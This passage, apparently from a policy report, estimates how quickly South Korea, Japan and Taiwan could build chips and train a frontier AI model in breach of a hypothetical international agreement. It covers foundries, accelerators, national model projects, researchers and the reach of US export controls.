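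Samsung's best-known 2 nm customer is Tesla, which has a $16.5 billion contract for its AI6 chip. Samsung will make the chip in Taylor, Texas, but a delayed engineering run has pushed volume production towards late 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*. Tesla's earlier AI5 also depends on the Texas plant (Liang, 2026, *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*). In July, *Samsung foundry to double 2nm design wins in 2026 on Broadcom talks* (Chen, 2026) reported that Samsung expected its 2 nm project wins to more than double in 2026 and was talking to Broadcom.

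Other large customers have not yet committed to Samsung. Its talks with Qualcomm had not settled price or yield by September (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, Qualcomm deepen 2nm talks as pricing and yield hurdles persist*). Amazon and Google are reportedly considering Samsung (Lee, 2026, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*). More orders would give Samsung's engineers practice with large AI chips, but much of the production would be in Texas, outside the Korean government's control.

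### Whether Korean accelerators could train a large model

Korean start-ups design accelerators mainly for running finished models. Training is more demanding because the chips must also calculate how to adjust every parameter, keep much more data in memory, and exchange the adjustments constantly. A chip with 16-bit arithmetic can usually do these calculations in principle, but its speed, connections to other chips and software determine whether it can do them at a useful scale.

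The Korean company Rebellions sells the ATOM-MAX card, which the telecoms company KT put in a server with a Korean language model in August 2026. The card performs 1.28 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and has 64 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM, according to International Business Times' *Korea's First Sovereign AI Appliance Ships* (2026). Again assuming 40% utilisation, a 90-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1.25 million of these cards, using about 440 megawatts before cooling. Each card can send about 64 gigabytes a second to its neighbours, compared with 900 for a Blackwell GPU inside an Nvidia rack. The cards would be idle most of the time for lack of data, so ATOM-MAX isn't realistic for training a frontier model.

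Rebellions' newer Rebel-Quad is much more promising. According to the company's 2025 description, it has 144 gigabytes of HBM and four logic dies of about 3.2 square centimetres each, which Samsung makes on its 4 nm process. Its stated speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, close to an H100's. At that speed, 160,000 of them could do the same run. They would need 640,000 logic dies, or about 7,000 wafers if half the dies work, and 640,000 HBM stacks, which Korean companies make in two or three days. Packaging would probably take longest, because Samsung's packaging lines are small.

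Rebel-Quad is still designed for running models rather than training them. Its connections between cards are slower than Nvidia's, and Rebellions has not publicly trained a large model on it. If the slower connections and immature software cut utilisation to 15%, the run would need about 430,000 cards, which would be a large order for Samsung's foundry and packaging lines but not an implausible one. A smaller run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 85,000 cards at the same utilisation.

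FuriosaAI, another Korean start-up, has a chip, RNGD, that uses SK Hynix memory and has about a quarter of an H100's 16-bit speed. TSMC makes its logic dies, so South Korea would lose its supply of the chip if Taiwan stopped deliveries.

South Korea has some experience of training models without Nvidia's chips. The software company Moreh said in 2023 that it had trained a Korean language model with 221 billion parameters on AMD's accelerators. Motif Technologies, a finalist in the government's national model contest, is a spin-off of Moreh (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*). AMD's software was far more mature than Rebellions' is, but people who have done this once would be very useful for a second attempt.

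### Japan's unfinished foundry

Japan's best chance of making its own advanced logic dies is Rapidus, which Toyota, Sony, SoftBank and five other companies founded in 2022. The government has committed at least $13 billion, and *Japan’s $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (Okasaka and Nussey, 2026) puts state support at $15 billion. Rapidus is developing a 2 nm process with IBM and has run a pilot line in Chitose, in northern Japan, since April 2025. It also plans to package and test chips at the same site, according to *Rapidus links 2nm chips, HBM and advanced packaging in AI foundry strategy* (Li, 2026).

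In November 2026, Bloomberg's sources said Rapidus had still not made a working cell of SRAM, the fast memory inside every advanced processor. 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026), a Chinese account of the story, explains that each cell combines several transistors that must match almost exactly, and that a processor can contain hundreds of millions of cells. A factory that can make single working transistors may therefore still be unable to make a processor. Rapidus had needed to solve the problem by the summer to stay on schedule. It replied that its research was confidential and that it still aimed to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026).

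Three weeks later, Rapidus postponed its AI chips. Faisal's *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (2026) reports that the company still intends to start making standard chips by March 2028, but that chips for AI data centres will follow in the year beginning April 2028 at the earliest. Rapidus blames its customers' growing demands, which require a more complex design kit, the information chip designers need to fit their work to the process. This is probably only part of the reason, since 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), relaying the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, says that work on the SRAM cells is also behind and that yields will take time to improve after production starts.

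Rapidus also lacks customers committed to buying in volume, though it had about 60 potential ones in July 2026, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). One executive told Okasaka and Nussey that a company that left TSMC might not be able to return. A Japanese government determined to have AI chips could place orders itself. This would also help Rapidus improve its yields, which foundries do largely by making many wafers and studying what fails. TSMC said in early 2026 that its second plant in Kumamoto would make 3 nm chips, which could bring a proven process to Japan at about the same time as Rapidus.

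Japanese companies have more experience than Korean companies with chips for training AI. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, designed its MN-Core processors for training and used them in a supercomputer that topped the world ranking for energy efficiency in 2020. Its newer work focuses on chips for running models, and in 2024 it chose Samsung to make a 2 nm chip. Fujitsu designed the processors in Fugaku, the national supercomputer, on which a Japanese team trained a language model with 13 billion parameters. That training run took roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP, while Grok 4's took about 17,000 times as much.

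SoftBank owns three foreign chip designers, but they help Japan less than that suggests. It holds about 90% of Arm, the British company whose processor designs are in nearly every phone, and all of Graphcore, a British maker of AI training chips, and Ampere, an American maker of server processors. Graphcore's chips have trained real models, though much smaller ones than today's largest. Most of the three companies' engineers live in Britain and the United States, and both governments could restrict the transfer of designs to Japan. TSMC makes most of the chips.

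Japan also has no nationally owned maker of HBM. Its last large DRAM maker, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron now owns Elpida's Hiroshima plant. SoftBank has set up Saimemory to develop a different kind of stacked memory with Intel, but Saimemory doesn't expect to sell any before about 2029. Until then, a Japanese accelerator would need Korean memory or the cooperation of an American company.

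### Taiwan's missing chip architecture

TSMC can make almost any logic die a customer designs, and Taiwanese design companies have helped foreign firms prepare AI chips for production. MediaTek has worked with Google on its TPUs, and Alchip has worked with Amazon on Trainium. This work includes designing the circuits that connect a chip to its memory and to other chips, and laying out the die in detail. The foreign customer usually designs the parts that do the calculating and writes the software. Taiwan's own AI chip start-ups, such as Neuchips, mostly make small chips for running models.

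A first national training chip would therefore need a new calculating core, a fast network between chips, and software that lets existing code run on it. Taiwanese companies could probably handle the rest. The government could shorten the work by choosing a simple design with a few large units for matrix multiplication, as Google did with its first TPU. Google built and deployed that chip in about 15 months, but it could only run models. A version that could train them took about two more years.

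Without South Korea's help, memory would be the other difficulty. But even if Micron's plants in Taichung met only a tenth of Taiwan's normal needs, they would make enough HBM for one cluster of 64,000 B300-type chips in just under three weeks.

### What years of export controls bought China

China shows how far a large state can get after years of effort and heavy spending. The United States began restricting Huawei's purchases in 2019 and cut the company off from TSMC in 2020. China's national chip investment funds have raised roughly $95 billion since 2014. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will sell the equivalent of about 23 million H100s that year, so Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

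Even this output depends heavily on foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will use Chinese HBM. At about half an H100's speed each, they equal 120,000 H100s, fewer than the 160,000 needed for a 90-day training run the size of Grok 4's. Another 750,000 use a slower type of memory, which makes them less suitable for training. The rest contain foreign memory, either smuggled or from the stockpile that Chinese firms built in 2024. That stockpile once held more than 10 million stacks, but Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

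China's factories also lack EUV scanners. SMIC, China's leading foundry, uses DUV machines and prints each fine layer in several steps, which raises costs and lowers yields. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could make 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, compared with TSMC's 325,000 at 3 and 5 nm.

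Taiwan and South Korea would start well ahead of China in manufacturing, because both already have EUV scanners, mature processes and HBM production. But China had time to build up stockpiles and a domestic machine industry while foreign suppliers were still selling to it, and it has large AI developers with a strong reason to use Huawei's chips and report their faults. Taiwan and South Korea have neither a home market of that size nor a substitute for CUDA that large developers already use. Japan would start behind China in logic and memory production but ahead in machines and materials. Nikon still makes advanced DUV scanners, so Japan might eventually copy SMIC's approach with mostly Japanese equipment.

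Foreign companies have also continued to service machines in China's chip factories. The MATCH Act, a US bill introduced in April 2026, would ban the servicing of important chipmaking machines in China, and TNW expects this to reduce the factories' capacity over time. The bill had not become law by 22 July, according to TrendForce (2026). A state that lost every foreign supplier at once would therefore probably achieve less than China has.

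### From decision to volume production

The time to volume production depends mostly on whether a usable design exists. A new training chip takes perhaps 15 to 24 months to design, and the first finished chips arrive five or six months later. They often contain errors, and fixing them and making a new batch can add about six months. The total is about two to three years. If the experts cited by ChinaTalk are right, factories without foreign service would fail before such a chip was ready. A state that expected to lose its suppliers on the first day would have to use a design it already had.

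These estimates count the time until a factory turns out thousands of accelerators a month, and they assume that suitable memory is available.

| State and chip | If foreign suppliers keep serving its factories | If they stop on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, Nvidia's existing design | Already in volume production | Output continues for weeks or months, then falls |
| Taiwan, new national design | 2–3 years | Unlikely within 5 years |
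| South Korea, Rebel-Quad | 8–12 months | Perhaps one batch before the factories fail |
| South Korea, new training chip | 2–3 years | Unlikely within 5 years |
| Japan, national design at Rapidus | 3–5 years | 10 years or more |

The estimates for a complete cutoff are the least certain because no advanced foundry has ever experienced one. The estimate of 8 to 12 months for South Korea is based on Samsung starting with blank wafers for both logic and memory, and on Rebellions' software being good enough by the time the chips arrive. If Rebellions had already ordered a large batch for ordinary customers, the first cards could be ready much sooner. The estimate of three to five years for Japan is based on Rapidus starting to make AI chips in 2028 or 2029 and then needing a year or more to reach good yields, with IBM and ASML helping throughout.

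## National AI models, developers and researchers

A state with enough chips would still need people who could train a frontier model on them. Of the three, South Korea comes closest to having them. Its best models are roughly a year behind those of the leading American companies, although no Korean developer is known to have done a training run near the size a breakout would require. Japan's models are probably at least two years behind, and Taiwan has no large model of its own to compare.

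### South Korea's model contest

In June 2025 the South Korean government announced a contest to build a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) that Koreans could train and run without depending on a foreign developer. Kan and colleagues report that 15 consortia applied. In August the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It evaluates the teams about every six months and gives the resources of eliminated teams to those that remain. The contest's total budget is about $350 million. In the first stage, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s for the three teams without large clusters and spent about $45 million on data.

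The first evaluation, in January 2026, removed two teams instead of one. NC AI came last, and the government disqualified Naver because its model used image and audio components from Alibaba's Qwen models. The Korea Times (2026) reported that LG's entry, K-EXAONE, led on 10 of the 13 tests. Motif Technologies then won an extra competition for the empty place. The government still picked a Naver-led consortium in September to build a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026).

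All four remaining teams published new models in the summer of 2026. In August the science ministry cut Motif, although it scored highest of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and office work. The ministry said Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

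The scoring system made this possible. The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points, according to *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* (서, 2026). If the ministry converted index scores proportionally, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth four contest points. Expert and user evaluations counted for another 60 points, and the ministry said Motif did worse on usability. A government planning a breakout would care more about raw capability and would probably want to bring Motif's engineers back.

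### What the Korean models took to train

All four models are mixtures of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each token (a word or piece of a word). The training compute therefore depends on the active parameters and not on the total:

C ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 33 billion active parameters and was trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, which gives an estimated 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. This estimate covers the main phase of training but not later phases such as reinforcement learning.

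| Model and developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | C in FLOP | Index score, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3, Motif Technologies | 314 billion | 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 47 |
| Solar Open 2, Upstage | 250 billion | 15 billion | 12 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 37 |
| A.X K2, SK Telecom | 688 billion | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 35 |
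| K-EXAONE 2.0, LG AI Research | 750 billion | 37 billion | Not in LG's model description | Unknown | 31 |

Grok 4 took about 300 times as much training compute as A.X K2, and even GPT-4, from 2023, took 13 times as much. The largest Korean run with published figures, LG's EXAONE 4.0, is older than all four models. Its 2025 technical report gives 32 billion parameters, all of them active, and 14 trillion training tokens, or about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Upstage's compute fell between stages. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's first model, which had 12 billion active parameters and was trained on 19.7 trillion tokens, or about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

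The contest's chips can support only relatively small training runs. The government provided about 768 Nvidia B200s in the first half of 2026, probably to each team. Another 2026 model ran at 21% of its chips' peak speed during steady training, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). At that rate, 768 B200s running continuously for six months would deliver about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1% of the compute used to train Grok 4. In *Korea's Flagship AI, Completed with Proprietary Technology*, LG blames Korea's earlier focus on small models on a shortage of data centres and high-performance chips.

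Of the table's three models with known compute totals, the one trained with the least compute scored highest, so something else must explain the ranking, most likely data and later training. Motif drew about 70% of its training data from Nemotron, a public collection from Nvidia. *Motif 3* (2026) describes how Motif then trained seven specialist models, six of them by reinforcement learning, and taught a single general model to imitate them all. Upstage did something similar with 12 specialists.

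This reliance on public data helps a state that expects to lose foreign help, because it can copy the data in advance. South Korea lacks good Korean text. *Nvidia, KAIST tackle Korean AI's data shortage* (Jie, 2026) describes a five-year, $300 million collaboration between Nvidia and the Korean university KAIST that will produce such text. But Upstage's training mixture is more than 80% English, and the shortage probably has little effect on abilities such as coding and science.

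### How far behind the frontier South Korea is

Index scores from different dates are a poor guide to progress because Artificial Analysis keeps making the tests harder. K-EXAONE scored 32 in January 2026, but Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE* now gives the same model an estimated 14. Its successor's score of 31 in August was therefore an improvement.

Scores on tests that have not changed can be compared with those of older American models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, SK Telecom's *A.X K2* reports a score of 27.8% for the company's model, while OpenAI reported 24.8% for GPT-5 in August 2025. The two models are almost equal on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. These results put A.X K2 about 11 months behind. Opper's *Motif 3* lists a score of 37% for Motif 3 on Humanity's Last Exam, close to what Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro in November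 2025, a gap of about eight months. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 solved 68.2% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, less than Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, so it was more than 14 months behind.

These figures may overstate the Korean models' abilities, since developers can train models to do well on well-known tests. The gap is also wider on tasks with many steps. When allowed up to ten searches, A.X K2 answered 9.3% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, while the Chinese model GLM-5.1 answered 29.1%.

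Chinese open-weight models outperform Korean ones on almost all tests. In LG AI Research's own results, published in *K EXAONE 2.0 750B A37B*, K-EXAONE 2.0 beats DeepSeek V4 Pro on 3 of 24 tests and Qwen3.5, a model about half its size, on 5. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher even on Korean professional exams, 80.5% to 69.1%.

LG soon narrowed the gap with K-EXAONE 2.5, which it presented in November after eight more weeks of training. LG measured the model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, at 59.2%, slightly above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (황, 2026, *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상*). OpenAI had reported a slightly lower score for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, which again suggests a lag of about eight months. LG's claim of a 70% improvement across 24 measures is hard to interpret. The earlier version averaged 70.1 on 24 tests (권 and 서, 2026, *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원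 2.0' 공개*), and a 70% rise from there would exceed 100, so the company must have used different measures.

South Korea's best models at the end of 2026 seem to be 8 to 15 months behind the frontier. Measured by training compute, the lag is several years. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate it took about three and a half years to get from runs of A.X K2's size to Grok 4 in 2025. The overall lag is shorter than the compute lag because of better methods and public knowledge.

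### The frontier project planned for 2027

The contest originally aimed for about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Officials have since concluded that it can't reach that target, particularly after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026. In October they presented a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) of state investment (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). This would be half of the ministry's proposed AI budget for 2027 (The Korea Herald, 2026, *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model*).

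The plan sets aside 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, or about $290,000 per GPU, and 800 billion won for training data. Participating companies must add matching private money. The government's separate purchase of 10,000 recent GPUs in 2026, some of them also Vera Rubins, cost about half as much per chip (최 2026, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*). The plan's larger sum presumably also pays for buildings, networks and years of electricity.

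최 gives a Vera Rubin's speed as 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, but that figure is for 4-bit arithmetic. The speed is half that in 8-bit arithmetic, which is used to define an H100-equivalent, so each GPU is equivalent to about 8.8 H100s and the 10,000 GPUs would be 88,000 H100-equivalents. On the assumptions used for the reference values, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 33 days and one the size of Grok 4's in about 165 days, but would need nearly two years for 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. No disclosed cluster in South Korea comes close to this size.

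Officials call South Korea's new project a frontier project, but its stated target is the leading Chinese open-source models. Companies in the existing sovereign model contest told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require pooled resources. The contest's two finalists may join the new project or keep 1,000 GPUs each and specialise in industrial uses. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry expects to choose the finalists in February 2027 and start the frontier project in March. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee that the contest also began as an attempt at a frontier model, and that next year's frontier will be different from today's.

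The advancing frontier is a problem only while the race continues. If an agreement froze the frontier in early 2027, South Korea would have a funded project, a team that had just won a contest and a computing cluster on order. The agreement would have to count that cluster, because South Korea could use the same chips and people for a breakout.

### Japan's companies and Noetra

Japanese organisations have trained models from scratch at about the same scale as Korean organisations. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that also designs chips, trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens in 2024, using 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The National Institute of Informatics finished a 172-billion-parameter model late that year, using about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither model was near the frontier at the time. If Motif 3 was the best model from outside the United States and China in August 2026, every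 Japanese model scored below 47 on the index.

Sakana AI, also in Tokyo, has perhaps the best-known researchers. Former Google staff founded it in 2023, and one of them helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. The company became known for combining existing models and for automating parts of research, both of which need relatively few chips. Its experience would be very useful for adapting an open-weight model but less useful for managing a very large training run.

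Japan's largest AI plan is run by Noetra, a company with 44 investors, some of which lend it engineers. The government may give Noetra up to 1 trillion yen, roughly $6.5 billion. The company started full-scale development in July 2026 and plans to install 27,500 Rubin GPUs, according to *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project* (Hsiao, 2026). It is building a multimodal model, which handles images and other data as well as text, intended for robots and factories.

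Noetra's GPUs should begin operating in June 2028, according to an NEC press release of 17 July 2026. They would be equivalent to about 240,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 60 days or one of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in eight months. Under an agreement that froze the 2026 frontier, Japan's breakout capacity would therefore jump in mid-2028. In an open race, with frontier runs still growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, a frontier run in mid-2028 would require about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would take Noetra's GPUs about 20 years.

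SoftBank held about 13% of OpenAI after the investment it announced in early 2026, which entitles it to a share of the profits but not to a copy of any model. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the board, and the company trains its models in the United States, under American law. SoftBank's joint venture with OpenAI sells Japanese companies access to the models, but OpenAI could end that access. Such a large investment in OpenAI may also make SoftBank less willing to help the Japanese government break an agreement. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions, which trains Japanese models, would be more useful in a breakout than the shares.

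### Taiwan's public model and Wistron's gift

Taiwan's best-known language models start from American ones. The state-funded TAIDE project has trained Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma further on Taiwanese text. Foxconn's FoxBrain, from 2025, is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that the company trained further on 120 H100s for about four weeks. This training took 2,688 GPU-days, or about 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

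In August 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Wistron promised a larger contribution. It will give 2.4 million hours of AI computing in 2026 and support what Lee (2026), in *Wistron backs Taiwan's sovereign AI effort with 2.4 million computing hours*, calls Taiwan's first open-source language model for three years. If these are hours on an H100 at 40% utilisation, they amount to:

2.4 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

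The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a utilization of 21%, at which the total would be 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for H100s and 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for B300s. The central figure is one-sixth of GPT-4's training compute, 3.5% of the low reference value and 0.7% of Grok 4's training compute. About 270 GPUs running for a year would supply 2.4 million GPU-hours, and Taiwanese plants package that much computing power in roughly five minutes.

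The gift is still large enough for a capable developer to train a strong model. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million GPU-hours for the final training of DeepSeek-V3, which was among the best open-weight models in the world at the end of 2024. The GPUs were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. DeepSeek also had about 200 researchers and engineers, extensive earlier experimental work and practice with smaller models, which the gift does not provide.

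| State | Largest disclosed home run | Share of Grok 4's compute | Lag at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, EXAONE 4.0 | 0.5% | 8–15 months |
| Japan | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, National Institute of Informatics | 0.4% | Probably two years or more |
| Taiwan | About 10²³ FLOP, FoxBrain, on top of a Llama model | 0.02% | No large model trained from scratch |

The lag for Japan is a judgment, because developers there have published few results on the tests used for American models.

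### Researchers

Nobody publishes a count of the people who can train a very large model. South Korea has at least six teams that have trained language models from scratch. If each has 50 to 200 people who worked directly on training, the total is 300 to 1,200. Japan may have a similar number in smaller groups. Taiwan probably has fewer than 100, and most of their experience is in adapting other people's models. These are guesses, but the highest would be enough to staff one breakout project, since DeepSeek needed only a couple of hundred people.

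Experience at the necessary scale is much rarer. Large runs fail in ways that small ones don't, and Korean engineers have found and fixed several such faults. At LG, numbers inside the enlarged model grew out of control in its deeper layers. At Motif, a standard safeguard against instability pushed some of the model's weights towards zero, and the engineers had to work out a different rule. A run on 64,000 B300s would be dozens of times larger than any run the contest has funded, and would bring new faults that someone at a frontier company has usually seen before.

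Many of the people with that experience have emigrated. The Bank of Korea estimated in December 2025 that about 16% of Korean AI specialists worked abroad. It also found that AI skills raised pay by about 6% in South Korea and 25% in the United States. According to Kan and colleagues, the government offered each of the first five contest teams about $1.4 million to recruit from overseas, and only Upstage accepted. That amount might be less than one leading researcher in California earns in a year.

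Chip companies compete for the same graduates at home. SK Hynix agreed in 2025 to pay out 10% of its operating profit as bonuses. That year's profit was about 47 trillion won, so the bonus pool was about 4.7 trillion won, or around $100,000 per employee on average. The state plans to invest the same amount in the entire frontier project. TSMC's bonuses for the same year came to roughly $80,000 for each employee in Taiwan. Most of these employees are hardware engineers who would need retraining before they could help with a model. But some write low-level software or run large computing systems, and a developer working with a cluster of unfamiliar Nvidia machines would badly need them.

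A government could move existing AI developers and researchers into a breakout project faster than it could train new ones. South Korea already lets some young engineers work at approved companies and institutes instead of serving in the army. Bringing researchers home from American companies would be harder, because the researchers would give up most of their pay and possibly their right to return to the United States.

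### Starting from an open-weight model

The Korean contest forbids foreign model weights, and Naver lost its place for using two borrowed components. The government could drop that rule in a day and start from the best Chinese model it had already downloaded. The developer could not take back the copy, and licence terms would be unlikely to deter a state that was breaking an international agreement.

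How much time an open-weight model saves depends on the number of chips. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, so its main training phase took about 10²⁵ FLOP. The 768 B200s of the contest's second stage would need nearly 11 months to repeat that phase at 21% of peak speed. A breakout cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about three days. The open-weight model therefore saves little computing time for a state with a large cluster. Its value is that the state can skip experiments, data preparation and failed runs.

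In the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the South Korean developer Upstage describes carrying over 5.7 billion parameters from its own previous model, about 2.3% of the new model's total. In a test on a slightly smaller model, the version with inherited weights needed 12.6 billion training tokens to reach the same accuracy that the version without them reached after 21.5 billion, 1.7 times as many. The 9 billion tokens saved are less than 0.1% of the 12 trillion in the full run, but the advantage was still growing when the comparison ended, so the final saving could be larger.

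LG went further and enlarged its whole 236-billion-parameter model to 750 billion. LG's co-director Lim Woo-hyung said small models alone would not close the gap with global companies (박, 2026, *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전"*). The larger model at first scored only moderately better, and the gains on multi-step tasks came with the eight weeks of extra training. This suggests that a competent team can improve an existing model a lot in two months if the model has room to improve.

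Starting from a Chinese open-weight model might save South Korea three to six months, roughly how far its own models trail the best open-weight ones. It might save Japan a year and Taiwan more, since Taiwan would otherwise have to build a pretraining team from almost nothing. These estimates are rough. The state would still have to close the gap between Chinese models and the frontier, which Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 at about seven months on average. Most of that work would be reinforcement learning, which needs many tasks whose answers a computer can check. Passing the frontier would probably require a larger base model, and therefore a full training run.

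### Using AI systems as researchers

AI systems now write most of the code for some AI research and can run many experiments unattended. This could partly make up for a shortage of experienced people, but it can't speed up the chips. If P is the normal preparation time, w the share of it that goes on waiting for experiments, and s the factor by which AI speeds up everything else:

preparation with AI = P × (w + (1 − w) / s)

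If preparation normally takes six months and half of that is waiting, AI that triples the speed of the other half cuts the total to four months. Even infinitely fast AI researchers could not shorten it to less than three. The training run takes as long as before, although good AI monitoring might catch faults sooner and reduce how much of the run engineers have to repeat.

This shortcut depends on access to foreign models, because the systems that are best at research belong to American companies. Kan and colleagues note that the US government has already temporarily banned one of them. Access could be cut off within hours, well before a months-long breakout was complete. Even while access lasts, each request to an American model passes through its developer's servers, so a state using one to plan a forbidden training run might reveal the plan to the people it wanted to hide it from.

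After a cutoff, the state could run open-weight models on its own machines. SK Telecom tested A.X K2 on four B300s, so 100 copies would need 400 of these chips, less than 1% of the breakout cluster. The main limitation is that these models are less capable. If they made the work 1.5 times as fast instead of three times as fast, preparation in the example would take five months, and the state would save one month instead of two. Taiwan would be affected most because it has the fewest experienced people to make up the difference.

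## Foreign control over the three states' chips and choices

The United States could cut all three states off from American AI models within hours and from most American chipmaking support within days. Neither step would stop a training run on accelerators that local organisations had already installed. Washington has more leverage through defence and trade, because all three states depend on American protection and sell heavily to American customers. China could also do great harm, especially to Taiwan.

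### What US export law covers

The foreign direct product rule, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, extends US export controls to certain goods made in other countries with American technology. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* covers items made directly from specified US technology or software, and items made in a plant whose essential equipment was itself made directly from such technology or software. Essential equipment includes testing machines, and some versions of the rule cover even unfinished wafers.

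The US Foreign Direct Product Rule can apply to a product that contains no American parts. *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for Japanese exporters, contrasts this with an older rule that usually applies only when controlled American content exceeds 25% of a product's value. A Japanese machine can also bring a factory's output under US law if the machine's technology came from the United States. Nearly every advanced chip line in the three states uses American machines, so its output probably meets the rule's test for production equipment.

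The rest of the test concerns where the goods are going and who will use them. The summary table in BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lists destinations such as China, Russia and Iran, along with certain organisations on the Entity List, a US blacklist. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are not among the listed destinations, so TSMC doesn't normally need a US licence to supply a Taiwanese data centre.

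The Commerce Department could change this by adding the breakout's developer, data centre or sponsoring ministry to the Entity List under either of two labels, one first used for Huawei and the other used for Chinese supercomputing organisations. Suppliers would then need a licence to sell the listed body almost anything made with US tools. Hamamoto points out that both labels apply even to sales between companies in Japan, although Japan is exempt from several other versions of this licensing rule. The hard-drive maker Seagate paid a $300 million penalty in 2023 for breaking the rule by selling to Huawei.

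### How an order would reach the factories

The Commerce Department can also bind a single company by sending it a letter. The law firm briefing *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025) explains that the recipient of an "is informed" letter must comply as if the requirement were in the regulations. The government used such letters to stop the sale of chip design software to China in May 2025. *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025) confirmed that Siemens' software business complied, although its parent company is German. When BIS withdrew the letters in early July, Cadence immediately began restoring its customers' access, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

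The U.S. government could stop an American toolmaker's engineers from working in TSMC's or Samsung's factories by sending the toolmaker a letter. An order to TSMC would be harder to enforce, since Taiwan's government could order the company to do the opposite. But TSMC would have a lot to lose in the United States, where its planned investment rose to $265 billion in July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Samsung's plant in Texas would also be at risk. SK Hynix has fewer American factories at risk, but it relies on American customers and machines, and a December 2024 BIS rule already controls exports of high-bandwidth memory to China and some other destinations.

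Tokyo Electron would face similar pressure over servicing its machines. ChinaTalk writes that if the company defied a US order, the United States could fine it, cut it off from American technology or seize its assets. Washington has usually given Japan and the Netherlands time to adopt matching controls. The MATCH Act, the bill on servicing chipmaking machines in China, would limit that time to 150 days, after which the United States would act alone, according to Senate Democrats. A House committee approved the bill on 22 April 2026, as recorded in AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. In a breakout, Washington would probably not wait 150 days, because the forbidden model might be finished by then.

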